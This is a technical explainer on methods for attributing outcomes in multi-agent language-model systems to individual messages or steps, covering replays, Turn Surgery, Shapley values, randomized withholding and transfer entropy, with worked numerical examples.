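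An agent's stated reasons do not reliably show what changed its mind either. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read other agents' messages and made them answer immediately. Depending on the model, 48.5 to 65.4 percent of the answer changes that followed a debate message already appeared in these immediate answers, compared with 12.6 to 35.4 percent when agents reconsidered alone. Many of the debating agents had therefore settled on an answer before they wrote any reasoning for it.

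### Running a replay

A replay has five steps:

1. Restore the conversation as it stood just before the chosen message.
2. Delete the message or put another in its place.
3. Let the agents continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Do the same with the original message in place.
5. Compare the two sets of outcomes.

The choice in step 2 determines what the replay measures.

| Change to the message | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
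|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The effect of the message being there at all | Later agents may react to the gap |
| Replace it with a neutral reply | The effect of its content | A bland reply may also be unusual |
| Resample it, so that the same agent writes it again | Whether it was better or worse than the agent's usual message | An agent that always says the same thing gets no credit |
| Change one claim in it | The effect of that claim | Someone has to write a realistic alternative |

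Deleting the critic's message could leave the planner with a review step that contains no review, which never happens in normal operation. Chen and colleagues prove that running more replays does not remove the bias this can cause when the aim is to value one particular message. They instead compare the message with others the same agent might have written. But if the critic objects to old data every time, resampling its message would change nothing, even if the team would fail without the objection.

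*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) combines two of these changes. The next agent starts from the same point each time and receives the real message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format. Comparing the last two shows how much the agent reacts to receiving any message.

A replay can also keep a message's words and change only its apparent sender. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved identical wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from a user, a tool or memory. The model's correction rate changed by 23 to 93 percentage points.

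### Variation between unchanged reruns

The fourth step is necessary because replayed conversations change even when nobody edits them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had agents play Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents. They ran 4,335 replays of game days from saved positions, most of them with one player's messages reworded. In unchanged replays, 14.2 percent of the other players' votes and 9.3 percent of night actions differed from the original game. When one player's language was simplified, about 16.3 percent of votes differed. The difference of about two points in votes was not statistically significant. Without the unchanged replays for comparison, all of the changed votes would have looked like effects of wording.

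Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one), reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of one coding agent and found that the median run first differed at the fifth token at the default temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero.

Suppose the researcher ends on 45 servers in 70 of 100 reruns that keep the critic's objection in message 3, and in 20 of 100 reruns without it. The objection raises the chance of ending on 45 by 50 percentage points, with a standard error of 6 points. With only ten reruns of each kind, the standard error would be 19 points. A single replay without the objection that ended on another figure would be almost no evidence of influence, because 30 percent of the reruns that keep the objection also end on another figure.

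Some systems give identical results when rerun, but small changes in wording can still alter the outcome. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran committees of five agents for 20 rounds on a system with no random variation. Rephrasing the scenario without changing its meaning often led to a different decision. A replay that deletes an objection should therefore include a second control in which the objection stays but the wording changes. If rewording changes the decision as often as deletion does, the effect of the deletion may not be due to the objection's content.

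### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) introduced a tool in June 2026 that applies this method to the steps of an agent's run. It can resample a step, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. It then runs the agent forward many times and reports the change in the failure rate with a confidence interval.

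Resampling one step also reruns every step after it, so an early step can appear to matter when it does not. For example, suppose a three-step run fails whenever the second step goes wrong, which happens 30 percent of the time. In the run under study, the second step went wrong.

| Step resampled | Steps that run again | Failure rate | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 70 points |
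| 2 | 2, 3 | 30% | 70 points |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0 |

Step 1 seems as important as step 2 only because resampling step 1 also resamples step 2. Shah's rule is to name the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which here is step 2. After step 2, a new decision can no longer prevent the run from failing.

The rule finds the last chance to avoid a failure, which may come after the original mistake. If the researcher gets a figure wrong and the critic misses the error, which it would catch half the time, resampling the critic's review would prevent the failure in half the replays, so the rule would select that review. The result also depends on the number of replays, because a small sample can hide a real effect at a late step, so that the rule selects an earlier one.

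Shah tested the tool on simulated runs with known causes. In a three-step run with a decisive middle step, the rule picked that step. In another, the run failed only if two steps both went wrong. Shah's exact answer implies that each step went wrong 30 percent of the time. Resampling the earlier step also reruns the later one, so the failure rate drops from 100 to 9 percent. Resampling only the later step lowers it to 30 percent. The two drops add up to 161 percentage points, although the steps together account for only 91.

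The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging each participant's added effect over all orders of joining. Here the participants are steps, and a step joins when it is kept as it was in the failed run. Keeping either of the two steps alone raises the failure rate from 9 to 30 percent, and keeping both raises it to 100 percent. Each step therefore adds 21 points if it joins before the other and 70 if it joins after, for an average of 45.5. Shah's estimates were 44 and 45 points, and close to zero for a third step that had no effect.

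These tests show that the calculations work on simple programs, but not how well the tool handles real agents, where nobody knows the true causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah does not report how often an unedited replay matches the original run. The tool does not cover agent tools with real side effects, such as one that issues a refund.

### Turn Surgery

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger test. A simulated user gave five models tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems, revealing each task a little at a time. The models often did worse than when they received the whole task at once. The method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", then resends the recorded user messages while the model rewrites its later replies.

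The researchers selected 237 of the 977 conversations in which performance had clearly dropped. They neutralized each earlier reply in turn, which gave 1,440 valid replays. Averaged over conversations, 31.5 percent of replacements improved the final score, 10.8 percent lowered it, and 57.6 percent made no difference. At least one replacement helped in 63.7 percent of the conversations, and two thirds of those had more than one reply whose replacement helped.

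A reply's position in the conversation was a poor predictor of whether it mattered. Removing an earlier reply helped slightly more than removing a later one, but the correlation was weak (−0.139). The number of user messages between the reply and the end of the conversation had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it (−0.005). A rule that credits or discards messages by age would therefore miss most of the effects found in these replays.

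The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers compared each replay with the original result instead of a set of unchanged reruns. On the tasks scored as right or wrong, every selected conversation had failed, so random variation could only look like an improvement. Each conversation had about six replays. If an unchanged rerun had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, at least one of six would succeed in 47 percent of conversations, which is close to the 48.4 percent in which Turn Surgery turned a failure into a success at least once. When the researchers reran 60 of the replays with the strongest effects twice at temperature zero, all three runs agreed on whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing in 71.7 percent of cases.

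Another test gives better evidence that earlier replies matter. The researchers neutralized all the earlier replies in 2,973 conversations. These included successful conversations, so random variation could lower scores as well as raise them. The average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95 percent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). Padding the neutral replies to the original length made almost no difference in a smaller sample. The effect varied by model, and DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149.

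These conversations were between one model and a user, and the replays kept the user's messages fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real user might have replied differently. In a team of agents, keeping the other agents' messages fixed can change the answer completely, as the next example shows.

### Who gets credit for an echo

Suppose agent A states a fact, agent C learns it from A and repeats it, and a third agent makes the right decision if the fact appears anywhere in the conversation.

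If we delete either A's or C's message from the finished transcript, the fact is still there in the other. Deleting only one doesn't change the decision, so each message seems to have no influence, yet deleting both would make the decision fail.

The Shapley value credits each agent i with

φ(i) = (1/n!) Σ [v(agents before i, plus i) − v(agents before i)],

where v is the value of the outcome with a given group of agents, n is the number of agents, and the sum runs over all n! orders of joining. Let v be 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one.

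| Agents included | Fixed transcript | Conversation run again |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| C only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the fixed transcript, whichever agent joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each agent half the credit, because their messages are interchangeable in the transcript.

When the conversation runs again without A, C never hears the fact and so never repeats it. C then adds nothing in either order, and A gets all the credit. This result requires no record of sources, because the replay shows that C's statement depended on A's.

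An agent that repeats others can still deserve some credit. If C would have found the fact without A 60 percent of the time, the value of C alone would be 0.6. A would then get an average credit of (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, and C would get 0.3. If the third agent could read only C's messages, the decision would need both A and C, and they would share the credit equally even when the conversation was replayed.

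Real agents do echo each other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied pairs in which one agent planned and the other was supposed to reason. During training, the second agent often began to summarize or copy the first. The researchers detected this by hiding one message and measuring how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. This takes much less compute than a replay, but it covers only one step and leaves the rest of the transcript fixed.

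### The number of replays

An exact Shapley calculation requires the outcome for every possible group of agents. Ten agents form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, so 20 runs of each require 20,480 replays. If each replay has 60 messages, the agents write more than a million messages in total. Dividing credit among 20 messages instead of ten agents would raise the number of groups to 1,048,576.

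To reduce computation, Shah's tool samples random orders of joining and averages the effect each agent adds. With ten agents, each order needs 11 runs, starting with no agents and adding one at a time, so a hundred orders take 1,100 runs. If the outcome is success or failure, the standard error of each agent's credit is then at most 0.1, which is precise enough to find a dominant agent but not to rank several similar ones.

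Removing one agent at a time takes even fewer runs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train pairs of agents. A team of ten agents would need 20 runs without each agent and 20 with the full team, for a total of 220 runs. But if two agents would each have supplied the same fact independently, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

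A developer who wants to estimate the value of one message needs fewer runs, because everything before it stays the same. Chen and colleagues ran four continuations from each alternative message in a two-agent team. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 continuations, close to the 0.73 between two separate sets of 16. A model trained on the same runs to predict the values reached only 0.29. For a fixed number of runs per message, the noise does not depend on the number of agents. But a longer conversation spreads the same total number of runs over more messages. With eight replays for five messages, a developer can compare fewer than two alternatives per message on average.

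### Agents with a past

A persistent agent brings its memory into the replay. If the researcher has already stored the figure of 50 servers, it may repeat that figure even when the replay omits message 2. The message would then seem to have had no influence, although the agent remembered the figure because of it.

Even a careful snapshot can omit something that affects the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed program choosing the actions. Five restored copies of each state matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving this position as well made all 24 states match the original run.

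Agreement among copies therefore does not show that a replay is faithful. The final grades were the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how often an unedited replay matches the original run, and found no published agent-replay method that reported this rate.

Events outside the conversation are harder to restore. A survey by Liu and Li (2026), *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, lists irreversible actions and changing online services among the limits of replay. If the planner has already ordered 50 servers, deleting the message that led to the order leaves an order that nobody had a reason to place. Earlier actions can also greatly affect later results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed several bugs in a row. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each fix started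 from correct code, but 36.5 percent when they inherited their own earlier changes.

The measured effect also depends on how long the replay runs. Shimao and colleagues ran committees of commercial models several times with identical settings and measured the distance between the runs' average preferences. On one health policy question, with no assigned roles, this distance grew by about 2 percent per round for committees of identical models and 10 percent for committees of different models. Between rounds 3 and 20, it grew by a factor of about 1.5 for the identical models and 5 for the different models. Showing agents fewer of the earlier arguments slowed the growth in all four scenarios tested.

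Other effects fade. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) made small changes inside a model at points where its two most likely next words were nearly tied. They followed 15 conversations in which this had changed the text. The wording stayed different in all 15, but a preference or decision changed in only four, and the final decision changed in three. A message's influence after three rounds may therefore be a poor predictor of its influence after 20.

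Over longer periods, agents adapt to one another. If the critic left for good, the planner might start checking the data's age on its own, and the critic's long-run influence would be smaller than one replay would indicate. The replay also has to use the same agents as the original conversation. If an operator has since replaced the researcher's model, the replay measures how the new model responds to an old conversation.

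### Withholding messages at random

An operator that cannot restore old conversations can experiment on new ones. For example, it could withhold the critic's message from the planner in a random tenth of conversations and compare the results with those of the rest. Because the conversations are chosen at random, they do not differ systematically from the others in difficulty, memory or outside events.

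The method needs many conversations. Suppose the team succeeds in 70 percent of 900 conversations with the message and 60 percent of 100 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 20. Withholding the message in half of the 1,000 conversations would narrow the interval to between 4 and 16, but the team would fail more often. The result is also an average, so it cannot show whether the critic's message changed last Tuesday's order.

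Persistent memory complicates the comparison. A planner that receives the critic's warning on Monday may remember it on Tuesday, when the experiment withholds a similar one, so the difference between the two groups understates the critic's influence. Assigning whole teams or long periods at random reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare. The planner may also get the same point from the researcher, and then the experiment measures only the effect of receiving it directly from the critic. Some messages, such as safety warnings, are too important to withhold.

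### Transfer entropy

Statistical measures need no intervention at all. Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past messages improve predictions of another's next message, beyond what the second agent's own past already reveals. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, adapted it to text by using a language model to make the predictions:

influence of Y on X = average of [log p(X's message | all earlier messages) − log p(X's message | the same, without Y's)].

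The measure uses base-2 logarithms, so the result is in bits. The researchers applied the measure to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. The persuader's messages provided 1.70 bits per token about the other person's replies, compared with 0.05 bits in the other direction. Personal stories were associated with lower values. Goodall and colleagues take this to mean that the stories did little to predict the next reply, which is different from failing to persuade.

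A common cause can produce high transfer entropy without any influence. Suppose the planner and the researcher both read a dashboard that shows high or low load at random each hour. The planner reports each reading immediately, and the researcher reports it an hour later. The planner's message perfectly predicts the researcher's next one, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely reports, even though the researcher would send the same message if the planner sent nothing. Including the dashboard readings in the prediction would lower the transfer entropy to zero, but only if they had been recorded. Agents built on the same language model also share a common cause, and it is much harder to record.

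The measure can also miss real influence. In the echo example, neither A's message nor C's adds anything to a prediction that already includes the other, so both agents get a value of zero, just as they do when we delete one message from the fixed transcript.

Transfer entropy is also harder to test when agents learn. Analysts often shuffle the data to see how large a value chance alone would produce, but *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such tests break down when behavior changes over time. Transfer entropy can still help an operator choose which messages to replay, provided that the operator computes it for groups of messages with the same content.
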